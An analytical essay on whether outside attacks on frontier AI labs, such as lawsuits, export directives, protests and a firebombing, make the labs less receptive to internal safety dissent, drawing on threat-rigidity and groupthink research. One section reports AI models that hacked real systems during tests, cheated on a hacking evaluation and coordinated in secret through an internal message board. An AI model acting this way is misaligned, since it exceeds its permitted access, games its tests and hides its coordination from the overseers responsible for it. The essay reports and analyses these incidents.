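# Outside hostility and internal safety dissent at AI companies

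## What counts as hostility, dissent and a receptive organization

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Unusually, some of their employees believe the product they are building could end human life. These employees sometimes object to what their company is doing, and it matters whether managers listen, because staff often know of a danger before anyone outside can.

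Since 2023 the same companies have come under attack from a rival in court, parts of the US government, protesters, and, once, someone with a firebomb. Such attacks might make a company more defensive and lead it to treat its internal critics worse. They might also help those critics, by giving them a new argument or by frightening managers who have been ignoring them. To find out which happens, we first need to define what counts as an attack and what it would mean for a company to listen more, or less, than before.

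### Hostility, scrutiny and competition

External hostility is action or speech by outsiders that members of an organization see as meant to harm it. Scrutiny can also hurt an organization seriously, but its members don't see it as meant to. Anthropic, for example, signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of serious security incidents at the company. METR's investigators get wide access to records, and employees may share confidential information with them. The findings could embarrass Anthropic badly, but a company that signs such an agreement hardly regards the investigators as enemies. Ordinary competition, such as winning customers with a better model, isn't hostility either, but a rival that goes to court over the company's right to exist in its present form has gone beyond that.

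It is hard to tell from a demand alone whether people will take it as hostile. On July 11, 2026, hundreds of people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner reading "STOP THE AI RACE" (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The two demands overlap a great deal, but a manager could still take the letter as advice and the march as an attack.

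Defining hostility by perception risks being circular, because defensive organizations tend to see enemies everywhere. If the only evidence that managers felt attacked is that they treated dissenters harshly, the link between hostility and harshness is true by definition. Evidence that managers felt attacked has to come from another source, such as what the company said about its critics at the time.

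### Where the attacks have come from

The clearest attack by a rival is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI, put $38 million into it in its early years and now runs a competing AI business. His suit accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of turning a charity into a moneymaking company without Musk's knowledge. During the case, in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a nine-person advisory jury found on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict. According to Semafor, OpenAI's lawyers had called the case "sour grapes", which is good evidence of how the company saw it.

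Government coercion is harder to classify. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer after a US export control directive ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. By July 6, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 were gone. An official could defend the directive as ordinary national security policy, while an Anthropic employee could as easily have read it as punishment. The Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk looks more like punishment, since a federal judge wrote of retaliation against government critics in striking down one form of the label, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). However, an appeals court upheld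 a parallel form, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

Public and political backlash can be hard to classify as either hostility or scrutiny. The Center for AI Safety described the November 2026 US midterm elections as favoring candidates who backed AI regulation. Most people who vote for regulation presumably want safer products and don't want to ruin any company. A more pointed example is Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which repeated a long-standing charge that Anthropic practices "doom marketing", meaning it advertises its products by warning how dangerous they are. People who accept such a charge will hold a company's safety warnings against it.

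Besides the July march, AI researchers and local people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day the company's shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

Violence clearly counts as hostility. On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the attack and said its headquarters had also received threats. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. The city's district attorney said the act also endangered "those who work for his company", according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). This matters here because an attack on a chief executive can make a junior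 engineer feel like a target.

Criticism from safety advocates is the mildest of these pressures in form and probably the most awkward for internal critics, because both groups start from the same premises. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, titled its November 24, 2026 newsletter "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public". An Anthropic employee who called a release reckless at that time would have been using the same word as the company's accusers.

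### The incidents of summer 2026

Much of the scrutiny in late 2026 stems from several incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI later found that they had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records, reported three break-ins on July 30, and later found a fourth. In each case, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the events as closer to operational failures. After a longer analysis, it withdrew that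 description and judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. Meta confirmed a similar case in August. The disclosures alarmed the public and, according to Nolan, "spooked" many researchers inside the labs.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for what unhappy members of an organization do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, party or state gets worse, its members can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or try to change it from within by complaining, arguing or organizing, which he calls voice. When people exit, managers may never learn why. Voice includes reasons, but it takes effort and can be risky.

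In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is an attachment that affects the choice between leaving and speaking, though people often misread it as a third course of action. Loyal members put off leaving, and because they expect to stay, they have more reason to try to improve the organization. Hirschman also saw that exit can both weaken and strengthen voice. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses its best critics. But a critic who could never leave is easy to ignore, so the possibility of exit gives voice some of its force.

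Events at Anthropic in September 2026 included examples of both exit and voice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, chose exit. He resigned and wrote publicly that "neither company is acting responsibly". Leaving was expensive, because he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Two colleagues who stayed used voice, publicly backing parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

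It is less clear whether this was also internal safety dissent, which means disagreement by current staff with their organization's decisions on the ground that they are unsafe. Hubinger's post, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted at more length, added that Anthropic "is trying its best". The same article quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki was giving a leader's view, and it would be odd to call that dissent. The July letter is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic itself had suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if other developers agreed to it, so an Anthropic employee who signed was not obviously contradicting the company. Counting every alarming public statement by lab staff as dissent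 would therefore give too high a number.

Whistleblowing means that an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organization. It is distinct from resigning in protest, because a whistleblower may stay in the job and a person who resigns may disclose nothing new.

### Speaking and being heard

The amount of dissent in a company depends on how many people are willing to speak. Receptivity is how likely the company is to hear a concern and act on it without punishing the person who raised it. The two are easy to confuse. Staff may raise no objections because nothing is wrong or because they are afraid. A burst of public criticism may mean that staff feel safe or that they have given up on raising concerns privately.

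Managers can thank every objector, punish none, and proceed exactly as planned, so a lack of punishment doesn't show that objections had any effect. The fact that Hubinger and Marks spoke in public suggests that they had little fear for their jobs, but it is not evidence that their employer changed a decision.

A dissent channel is a formal way for staff to object, with rules on who must answer and how the objector is protected. It is meant to provide both parts of receptivity, but many channels provide only one.

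### A model of the choice to speak

Some simple algebra helps to keep the effects apart. It is an illustration only, and nobody has measured its terms at a frontier lab. Take an employee who thinks that a decision is unsafe. Let *p* be the chance that speaking up changes the decision, *B* the value that the employee puts on changing it, *q* the chance of punishment for speaking, and *L* what that punishment would cost. The employee speaks up when

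*pB* > *qL*

*B* can include benefits to other people, and it is very large for someone who thinks a release could kill people. *L* includes dismissal, but also a missed promotion, colleagues who turn cold and, at companies that pay partly in shares, the loss of unvested stock. Rearranging gives *p*/*q* > *L*/*B*, with what the organization does on the left and what the person stands to gain or lose on the right. Hostility can therefore silence people even if their opinion of the danger has not changed.

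Suppose a researcher wants to delay a release until a safety test is complete. In arbitrary units, *B* is 100 and *L* is 30, while *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.20. The expected benefit of speaking, *pB*, is 10 and the expected loss, *qL*, is 6, so the researcher speaks. Then a press campaign accuses the company of recklessness. Managers begin to treat written objections as material for the next hostile article, become less willing to concede anything, and look harder at whoever wrote the memo. If *p* falls to 0.07 and *q* rises to 0.30, the expected benefit is 7 and the expected loss is 9, so the researcher keeps quiet. The researcher would still have spoken if only *p* had fallen (7 against 6) or only *q* had risen (10 against 9).

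The same kind of attack can have the reverse effect, making dissent more common even as it makes it more dangerous. Take a junior colleague with the same *B* and *L* whose word carries less weight, so that *p* is 0.05. With *q* at 0.20, speaking has an expected benefit of 5 and an expected loss of 6, and the colleague stays silent. Then a rival's lawsuit alleges that the company skips its tests. The company's lawyers badly want to show that it does not, so an objection about an unfinished test becomes useful to powerful people in the company. If *p* doubles to 0.10, the expected benefit rises to 10 and the colleague speaks, even if the tense atmosphere raises *q* to 0.30 and the expected loss to 9.

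People act on their estimates of *p* and *q*, which may be wrong. In a chilling effect, staff who were never punished see or hear of someone who was, raise their estimate of *q*, and fall silent. A company can thus be more receptive than its employees think and get no benefit from it. The model has no term for leaving the company, and it treats each person alone, although ten people who object together are harder to punish and harder to ignore than one. Hostility can also change *B*, because a loyal employee may count harm to the company as a personal loss, and so put a lower value on winning the argument if enemies are waiting to exploit the objection.

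### Showing that hostility was the cause

If a lab became less receptive in a year when outsiders attacked it, the attacks may not have been the cause. The obvious check is which came first, the hostility or the dissent, since dissent can also cause hostility. Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views by September 9, and the Center for AI Safety credited the resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention. A company that became less receptive that autumn could have been responding to the resignation, the outcry, or both. The summer's break-ins also make cause hard to establish, because they gave outsiders grounds for attack and insiders evidence in the same fortnight. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations afterwards. If internal objections did carry more weight in August than in June, the break-ins may explain the change better than anyone's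 reaction to them.

A comparison with calmer periods would help, but there are no recent ones. In 2026 the firebombing came in April, the Musk verdict in May, the export directive in June and the march in July. The companies were smaller and poorer during earlier quiet periods, so a comparison with those would also reflect the effects of growth. A better approach would be to follow similar objections inside one company over the few weeks before and after a sudden attack. The firebombing suits this well because OpenAI's internal affairs probably didn't determine its date, but the necessary records are private.

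Comparing labs avoids part of the difficulty. Anthropic was subject to the export directive, while OpenAI was the target of the firebomb and Musk's suit. If objections fared worse at the lab under attack but not at the other, a pressure that both labs share could not easily explain the difference. But there are only a few labs to compare, staff move between them, and some attacks, like the July march, are aimed at all of them.

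Each rival explanation would produce different evidence. The strongest is the race between developers. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as well aware of the risks but "locked in a race to get there first". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the international race, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Managers who think this way will reject objections that would slow them down and accept those that would cause little delay. In the model's terms, *p* falls for requests that would cause long delays, and *q* need not change.

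*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room on September 30, 2026, and that federal prosecutors later charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it. A company that makes such a discovery has good reason to restrict who knows what. But if security is the real motive, the restrictions should apply to everyone, and the company should punish a leak of good news as severely as a leak about safety.

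A stock-market listing gives a company reasons to control what its staff say in public, since securities rules limit communications around an offering and a senior employee's warning could move the share price. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 and began trading on November 19 in the largest share offering on record (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). If the listing is the reason for these controls, they should be tightest between those dates and affect public posts far more than internal memos. OpenAI's offering is running later, so the timing of controls at the two companies can be compared.

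Any effect of outside hostility should appear in cases that these explanations don't account for. If hostility has an effect, an objection that is easy to address and stays inside the company will still fare badly when it sounds like what the company's enemies are saying, and the employee who raised it will be at greater risk than a colleague who raised an equally easy-to-address problem that no outsider had mentioned.

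## How threat concentrates control and narrows information

*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981), a management paper, gives the best-known reason to expect an organization under attack to stop listening. It proposed that individuals, groups and organizations react to threat in much the same way, by taking in less information, letting fewer people decide, and falling back on what they already know how to do. If this is right, a frontier lab could ignore its safety staff even if no one in charge resented them. Managers would be considering less information and consulting fewer people when the staff objected.

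### The threat-rigidity hypothesis

In this theory, a threat is an event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999) defined it this way when they applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs. The definition is much broader than hostility, since it covers not only a lawsuit but also a shrinking market or a competitor's better product.

The argument about individuals starts with laboratory studies of stress, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s. People under stress pay attention to fewer things and tend to respond in the way they have practiced most. A manager who has dealt with ten hostile news stories by calling the lawyers may do the same when a researcher sends a memo about a failed safety test.

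When a group is under threat, its members draw together, support the existing leader (the rally effect) and press one another to agree. They pay less attention to unusual solutions and to the people who propose them, and the dominant members gain influence.

During a crisis, messages overload an organization's usual channels, so managers simplify what they pass on and rely on what they already knew. Senior people take over decisions their subordinates used to make, and formal procedures multiply. After an attack on an AI lab, for example, the authority to delay a release might move from a mid-level reviewer to an executive who has not read the test results and has many other decisions to make that day.

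In the earlier model, all this lowers *p*, the chance that speaking up changes the decision, but it need not affect *q*, the chance of punishment. The fall in *p* is uneven, because a researcher the chief executive still listens to may have more influence than before.

People often forget that the hypothesis also predicts when control will loosen. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, groups unite when they blame the threat on an outside source and expect to win. Staw and colleagues predicted that when groups blame their own failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls, leaders become less secure, dissent appears and control loosens.

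Frontier labs faced both outside attacks and failures of their own in 2026. Musk's suit was an outside attack that OpenAI defeated, so it should have united staff behind Altman. But OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, and the theory predicts more dissent after a failure like that. Leaders may still ignore that dissent.

Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could be appropriate when conditions change slowly, because repeating what worked last time may be right. It does harm when conditions change radically and old lessons no longer apply. A company that discovers its models have been helping one another cheat on a test is probably in that position. Plotnick and Turoff (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that people can reduce the harm by borrowing from crew training and high-reliability organizations.

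The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than its fame suggests. Staw and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and collected no new data. They warned that their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked, because those studies used overlapping rather than equivalent ideas of threat and control. Psych Safety considers the parallel between individuals, groups and organizations well argued but not demonstrated. That seems fair, since a nervous person who misses a cue and a company that centralizes its approvals may have little in common.

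Some newer experiments suggest that even individuals don't always become more rigid under threat. In Laycock's thesis research, people who made repeated choices under threat did worse and took longer to improve, as the hypothesis would suggest. However, they were less likely to persist with a choice and more responsive to short-term rewards. In a second set of experiments, threat led people to revise their beliefs more after each result and to act more consistently on whatever they currently believed. A manager who reacted this way might change plans after each new headline rather than cling to an old one, but a researcher worried about a slow-moving risk would be hardly better off.

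*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Management*) reviewed the threat-rigidity literature and found that the theory was popular but researchers had neglected to develop it. Studies that used it often strayed from its assumptions and core arguments. The review recommends that future work establish which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions, and follow the effects across levels and over time. So after four decades, researchers still don't know which threats make organizations rigid, which is what we would most need to know to predict how a hostile campaign would affect an AI company.

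In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five young, fast-growing Australian firms around the time of the global financial crisis and suggested that rigidity can cause trouble as well as result from it. A lab whose managers have never listened to staff may have more accidents and therefore attract more attacks. An outsider could then easily conclude, wrongly, that the attacks had made the managers stop listening.

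### Losing control and losing money

Some of the disagreement may arise because threats differ. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, predicts that people who face a loss will take more risks. Given a choice between a certain loss of $50 and a coin toss that loses either $100 or nothing, many people choose the coin toss, although the average loss is the same. Managers who think this way are likely to respond to a threat by trying something new, which is the opposite of rigidity.

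George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, try to reconcile the two theories by looking at what managers fear losing. Managers experiment when they fear losing money or other resources, but return to established practice when they fear losing control over what happens to the organization. The distinction draws on Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), who, in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, separated the two kinds of threat and tested how organizations responded. Threats had the effects that earlier work predicted, both directly and in combination with the organization's own characteristics, but opportunities did not.

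Managers only partly separate the two fears. In the studies that George and colleagues cite, the two dimensions correlated at .50 to .56, so each accounts for roughly 25 to 31 percent of the variation in the other. The theories also converge when losses are very large and very uncertain, because people facing such losses tend to behave as threat-rigidity predicts.

This gives a way to sort the attacks on frontier labs. The export control directive was close to a pure threat to control, since the government was deciding whom Anthropic could serve. It should have made the company more rigid. Losing subscribers to a boycott would be more likely to make managers experiment, and a safety researcher might have a better chance of getting an unusual proposal accepted during a boycott than in a quiet year.

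Retreating to established practice can help some internal critics. George and colleagues mention activist organizations whose leaders tried to keep control by adopting the structures that their many constituents expected. A lab in the same position might adopt safety measures that regulators already regard as normal. This would help staff who had been asking for those measures, but not those who wanted something less conventional, such as halting a training run.

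George and colleagues expect managers who can't tell which kind of threat they face to respond to both, taking symbolic actions that don't match their substantive ones. For example, a company might announce a new procedure for objections but continue to make decisions as it did before.

### Groupthink

Threat-rigidity explains why an objection might fail to reach the people in charge, while groupthink is about why nobody in the room raises it. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" The psychologist Irving Janis started from that question in *Groupthink*. He pointed out that Kennedy's advisers were exceptionally able, so stupidity couldn't be the answer, and proposed that members of a close group can come to want agreement more than a realistic look at their options.

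*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's full model of groupthink. Cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely when the group is isolated, its members are alike, its leader is not impartial and it has no methodical procedures. It also becomes more likely under stress, by which Janis meant that members face an external threat and have little hope of finding a better solution than their leader's. Recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma add to the risk by lowering members' self-esteem.

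A group in this state believes it is invulnerable and morally right. Its members stereotype their opponents, explain away warnings, keep their doubts to themselves and pressure anyone who doesn't. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and shield the others from unwelcome information. The group then considers few options, overlooks the risks of the one it prefers and makes no contingency plans. In the model's terms, *q* rises for anyone who speaks, whereas threat-rigidity can occur without that rise.

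A frontier lab seems to fit this description, since the work is hard, the moral dilemma is enormous and many of the staff share a sense of mission, but the list of symptoms is so long that it will fit most decisions that turned out badly. People have found groupthink almost everywhere they have looked for it, including in Ford's decision to sell the Edsel and the marketing of thalidomide.

Janis's cases also do little to show that outside threat causes the problem. Staw and colleagues noticed that all the cases behind the theory involved an external threat, and suggested that threat, rather than cohesion, might start the process. But Janis also cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of good decision-making, and Kennedy faced a far graver threat then than at the Bay of Pigs, so threat alone can't be enough to cause the problem. Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs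 have since provided new evidence about the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, much of which does not support Janis's account.

Aldag and Fuller describe an early test of groupthink theory, in which Philip Tetlock analyzed public statements by the leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases described policy issues more simply and referred to the United States and its allies more positively than leaders in the other cases, but they were not significantly more negative about their opponents. This is some evidence against the idea that a besieged group comes to see its enemies more negatively, although leaders may have been more careful in public than in private.

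A later case study is closer to the situation of an organization under public attack. In 1977 the trustees of Kent State University decided to build part of a gymnasium on ground where National Guardsmen had confronted and shot students in 1970. The decision was extremely controversial, and Hensley and Griffin found every major condition of groupthink among the trustees. Like most such studies, theirs did not compare the trustees with a board that faced similar anger and decided well. Two researchers who coded evidence about the Challenger space shuttle disaster admitted the same weakness and said their findings might fit any theory of poor decisions.

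### Experiments with threatened groups

In an experiment, researchers can vary threat and cohesion separately, which no historical case allows. By 1992, researchers had manipulated several of Janis's conditions for groupthink in six experiments and found few symptoms of it and no evidence of worse decisions. Groups proposed fewer solutions under directive leaders, but cohesion usually made no difference.

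Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, suspected that the threats in these studies had been too weak, because a student reading about a crisis at an imaginary school has nothing to lose. In their first experiment, they put 180 undergraduates into 60 groups of three and gave each group a problem about a car-parts assembly line, where work kept piling up in front of an aging worker named Joe. Coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, which the case ruled out, scored 1. Removing Joe, the solution most groups tend toward, scored 3, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7.

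The experimenters created threat in some groups by putting a video camera in the room and telling them that recordings of dysfunctional teams would appear in training classes on campus and at companies. The other groups heard only that they were trying out a new case. The experimenters created cohesion in some groups by giving them a shared name and name tags and having them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The remaining groups listed their differences. The average scores were as follows.

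| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cohesion** | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| **High cohesion** | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat improved the solutions of groups with little cohesion. Cohesive groups scored lower under threat (2.39 versus 3.40), though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. The combined effect of threat and cohesion was significant at the .01 level.

The students' own reports did not match Janis's predictions. Members of threatened groups said they were slightly less annoyed by dissent, and members of cohesive groups felt more comfortable raising objections. This may mean that dissenters faced no pressure. But Janis had warned that a group may tolerate harmless doubts and so convince itself that it welcomes disagreement. If he was right, a staff survey that finds a friendly atmosphere is poor evidence that a lab under attack is receptive to dissent.

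Another problem was that threatened students did not consistently report feeling more threatened. Turner and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 123 students in 41 groups, all of them cohesive, and a better measure of felt threat. This time the threatened students did report feeling more threatened. Unthreatened groups performed better, averaging 3.66 against 2.17 for threatened groups. A third set of groups faced the same threat but had an excuse for doing badly. The experimenters played background music and told them it would probably harm their performance, though it had made no difference in a pilot study. These groups averaged 3.68, about the same as the unthreatened groups.

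Turner and colleagues concluded that a threatened group works to protect its image, and that having an excuse lets it think about the problem. They suggested that remedies such as outside experts or an appointed devil's advocate could make matters worse if the group sees them as another threat to its image. In a real company, an excuse also has a drawback. Anthropic's first, milder account of its models' break-ins may have made them easier to discuss calmly, but the company later withdrew it.

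These are the best experiments on threat and groupthink, but their conditions were very different from those in an AI lab. Each group consisted of three students who had just met, the threat was embarrassment, and the outcome measured was the quality of a solution. The experiments did not measure whether groups ignored or punished a member who disagreed, and other research has done little to fill that gap. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* notes that hundreds of publications cite groupthink theory but only tens report tests of it, most of which found partial support. In *Organizational Tonypandy*, Fuller and Aldag (1998) called the whole experience with groupthink "an unfortunate episode" in research on group problem-solving.

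### Managers who doubt themselves

The closest evidence on receptivity comes from studies of individual managers. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) examined managers who doubt that they can meet the demands of their role. In a field study, these managers asked their staff for less input than other managers did, and their staff spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable as managers asked for less input, gave a worse evaluation to an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to implement the employee's suggestion. Defensiveness about their own competence accounted for the effect.

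This experiment covers both parts of receptivity. An unused suggestion means a lower *p*, and a worse evaluation is a mild form of the punishment in *q*. However, the threat was self-doubt, so the finding applies to external hostility only if attacks make managers doubt themselves, as some probably do. When respected safety researchers call a release reckless, they question whether the people in charge are competent. A firebomb or a jealous rival's lawsuit need not raise that question, and may even make managers feel vindicated. Criticism from fellow experts could therefore reduce managers' receptivity more than much nastier attacks do.

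Staw and colleagues predicted that dissent would appear when a group blamed its problems on its own failings, while Fast and colleagues found that managers who doubt themselves discourage it. Both could be true, so staff may speak up more after an embarrassing accident, just when their managers are least able to tolerate it.

### Warnings from before the attacks

If outside hostility makes labs stop listening to their staff, we would expect them to have listened better before it began. Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff were raising security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (AsiaOne ran the story as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*). Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign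 governments, could get sensitive information relatively easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. But the complaint that leaders put speed first also appears in a more recent case. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives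 answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

By the time of those emails, OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and faced far more hostility than in 2022. Yet the warnings fared about as badly in both periods, apparently for the same reason. A lab can therefore ignore its staff without being under outside threat, and the race between labs seems to explain these two cases better. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

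Hostility may still have an effect. If *p* was only 0.05 in the calm period, it could not fall much further, and any harm from later attacks would appear mainly in *q*. The cases are also hard to compare, because a complaint about a code repository is different from a complaint about monitoring a model. Reporters also tend to hear about warnings that later events seemed to confirm. Several of the former employees' accounts came out only after OpenAI had found the recording device.

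A defender of threat-rigidity could reasonably reply that OpenAI was under threat from Google all along, since the 1981 definition of threat is broad. That would preserve the theory, but it would make outside attacks only one of several threats, and probably not the most important one in this case.

In August 2026, the month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reported that on November 2 the company announced plans to bring outside researchers into a new security effort. So OpenAI made its largest known changes under intense outside pressure, which is the opposite of what a simple hostility explanation predicts.

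Security may be a special case, though, because a company that expects attacks has an obvious reason to improve its defenses. When Reuters asked about the ignored warnings, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and therefore invests heavily in security. A researcher who wants to delay a release can't count on outside threats to strengthen the argument in the same way.

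## When staff unite behind their leaders, in nations and in AI labs

Employees may also stop raising safety objections when they believe outsiders are attacking their company. They may decide that this is a bad time to criticize it, and may think less of a colleague who does. No manager has to ignore or punish anyone for this to happen. Sociologists and political scientists have long studied the same process in countries at war. Two episodes at frontier labs, one in 2023 and one in 2026, allow a rough check of whether it happens in AI companies too.

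### Conflict outside, unity inside

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in a 1908 essay on conflict that a group in a fight has to draw closer together. In peacetime, members who dislike one another can keep their distance. War forces them so close that they must either get along completely or split completely. Simmel therefore thought that a foreign war could unite a divided state or break it apart.

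Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, turned Simmel's remarks into a set of propositions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) and stated when they hold. Members must already think the group worth preserving, and they must see the threat as aimed at all of them. If many feel that the enemy threatens only some of the group, outside conflict speeds up the group's collapse. Coser contrasted Britain in the Second World War, where the German attack drew people together, with France, where it exposed how little held them together. Arthur Stein reviewed the research in 1976 and found support for the general claim, but added that the group must also be able to do something about the threat and have leaders with enough authority to hold it together.

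By these conditions, some attacks on labs should unite staff more than others. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk threatened the company's revenue, and so the value of every employee's shares. A recently hired engineer can much more easily regard a lawsuit over what Altman told Musk years ago as somebody else's problem.

Coser's point about dissent is more worrying for internal critics. He argued that groups that are always fighting come to resemble sects. They stay small, choose members carefully, expect total commitment and tolerate only slight departures from the common line. Dissenters have to give in or leave. Lenin's party was one of his examples. Larger groups that fight only now and then can let members disagree. One lawsuit therefore shouldn't turn a lab into a sect, but several years of lawsuits, blacklists and threats might, particularly if the lab already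 hires people for their belief in its mission.

Coser also distinguished cohesion from central control, whereas threat-rigidity theory tends to group them together. He thought that a united group doesn't need a strongman and that despotism is more likely where cohesion is missing. So a chief executive may take over every decision after an attack because staff have not united.

### The rally effect

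Political scientists have measured one form of this unity, the rally effect, in which support for leaders rises after an outside threat or attack. John Mueller introduced the concept in a 1970 study of the popularity of American presidents from Truman to Johnson. He counted events that were international, involved the United States and the president directly, and were specific, dramatic and sharply focused. They didn't have to be successes. Gallup found 83 percent approval for Kennedy, the highest of his presidency, shortly after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed.

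The best-known rally behind a leader followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 percent just before the attacks to 86 percent a few days after them and 90 percent later that month, and it stayed at or above 60 percent until early 2003. Most rallies are far smaller and fade within months. Bradley Lian and John Oneal found that, on average, the president's approval did not change after 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984. Even in 41 serious crises, Oneal and Anna Bryan found an average gain of only 1.4 percentage points. Sometimes the public turns on its leaders instead, as in Spain, where the governing party lost a general election three days after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, amid anger that ministers had blamed the wrong group.

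Amélie Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023), combined more than 300 studies with about 400,000 respondents. It found that terrorism tends to raise support for leaders, hostility to outsiders and conservative attitudes, but that these effects are small on average and vary a good deal with the kind of attack and the country. The surge in support for US leaders after the September 2001 attacks was an outlier, so it is a poor basis for expecting a firebomb or a hostile lawsuit to silence a lab's critics.

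Researchers disagree about why the public rallies behind a president in a crisis. The simplest explanation is patriotism, since people under attack identify more strongly with their country and the president represents it. In *Assessing the President* (1991), Richard Brody argued instead that the rally depends on opposition politicians, who usually supply the news with criticism of the president. In a crisis they hold back because they lack information or fear looking disloyal, so the public hears only praise and reasonably concludes that the president is doing well. Brody argued that the rally is weak or absent when opposition leaders criticize the president immediately.

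September 2001 fits both explanations, because people flew flags widely and the opposition had gone quiet. Congress authorized force against those responsible for the attacks, with only Representative Barbara Lee voting against it. She then received death threats and needed police protection, but her constituents re-elected her the next year.

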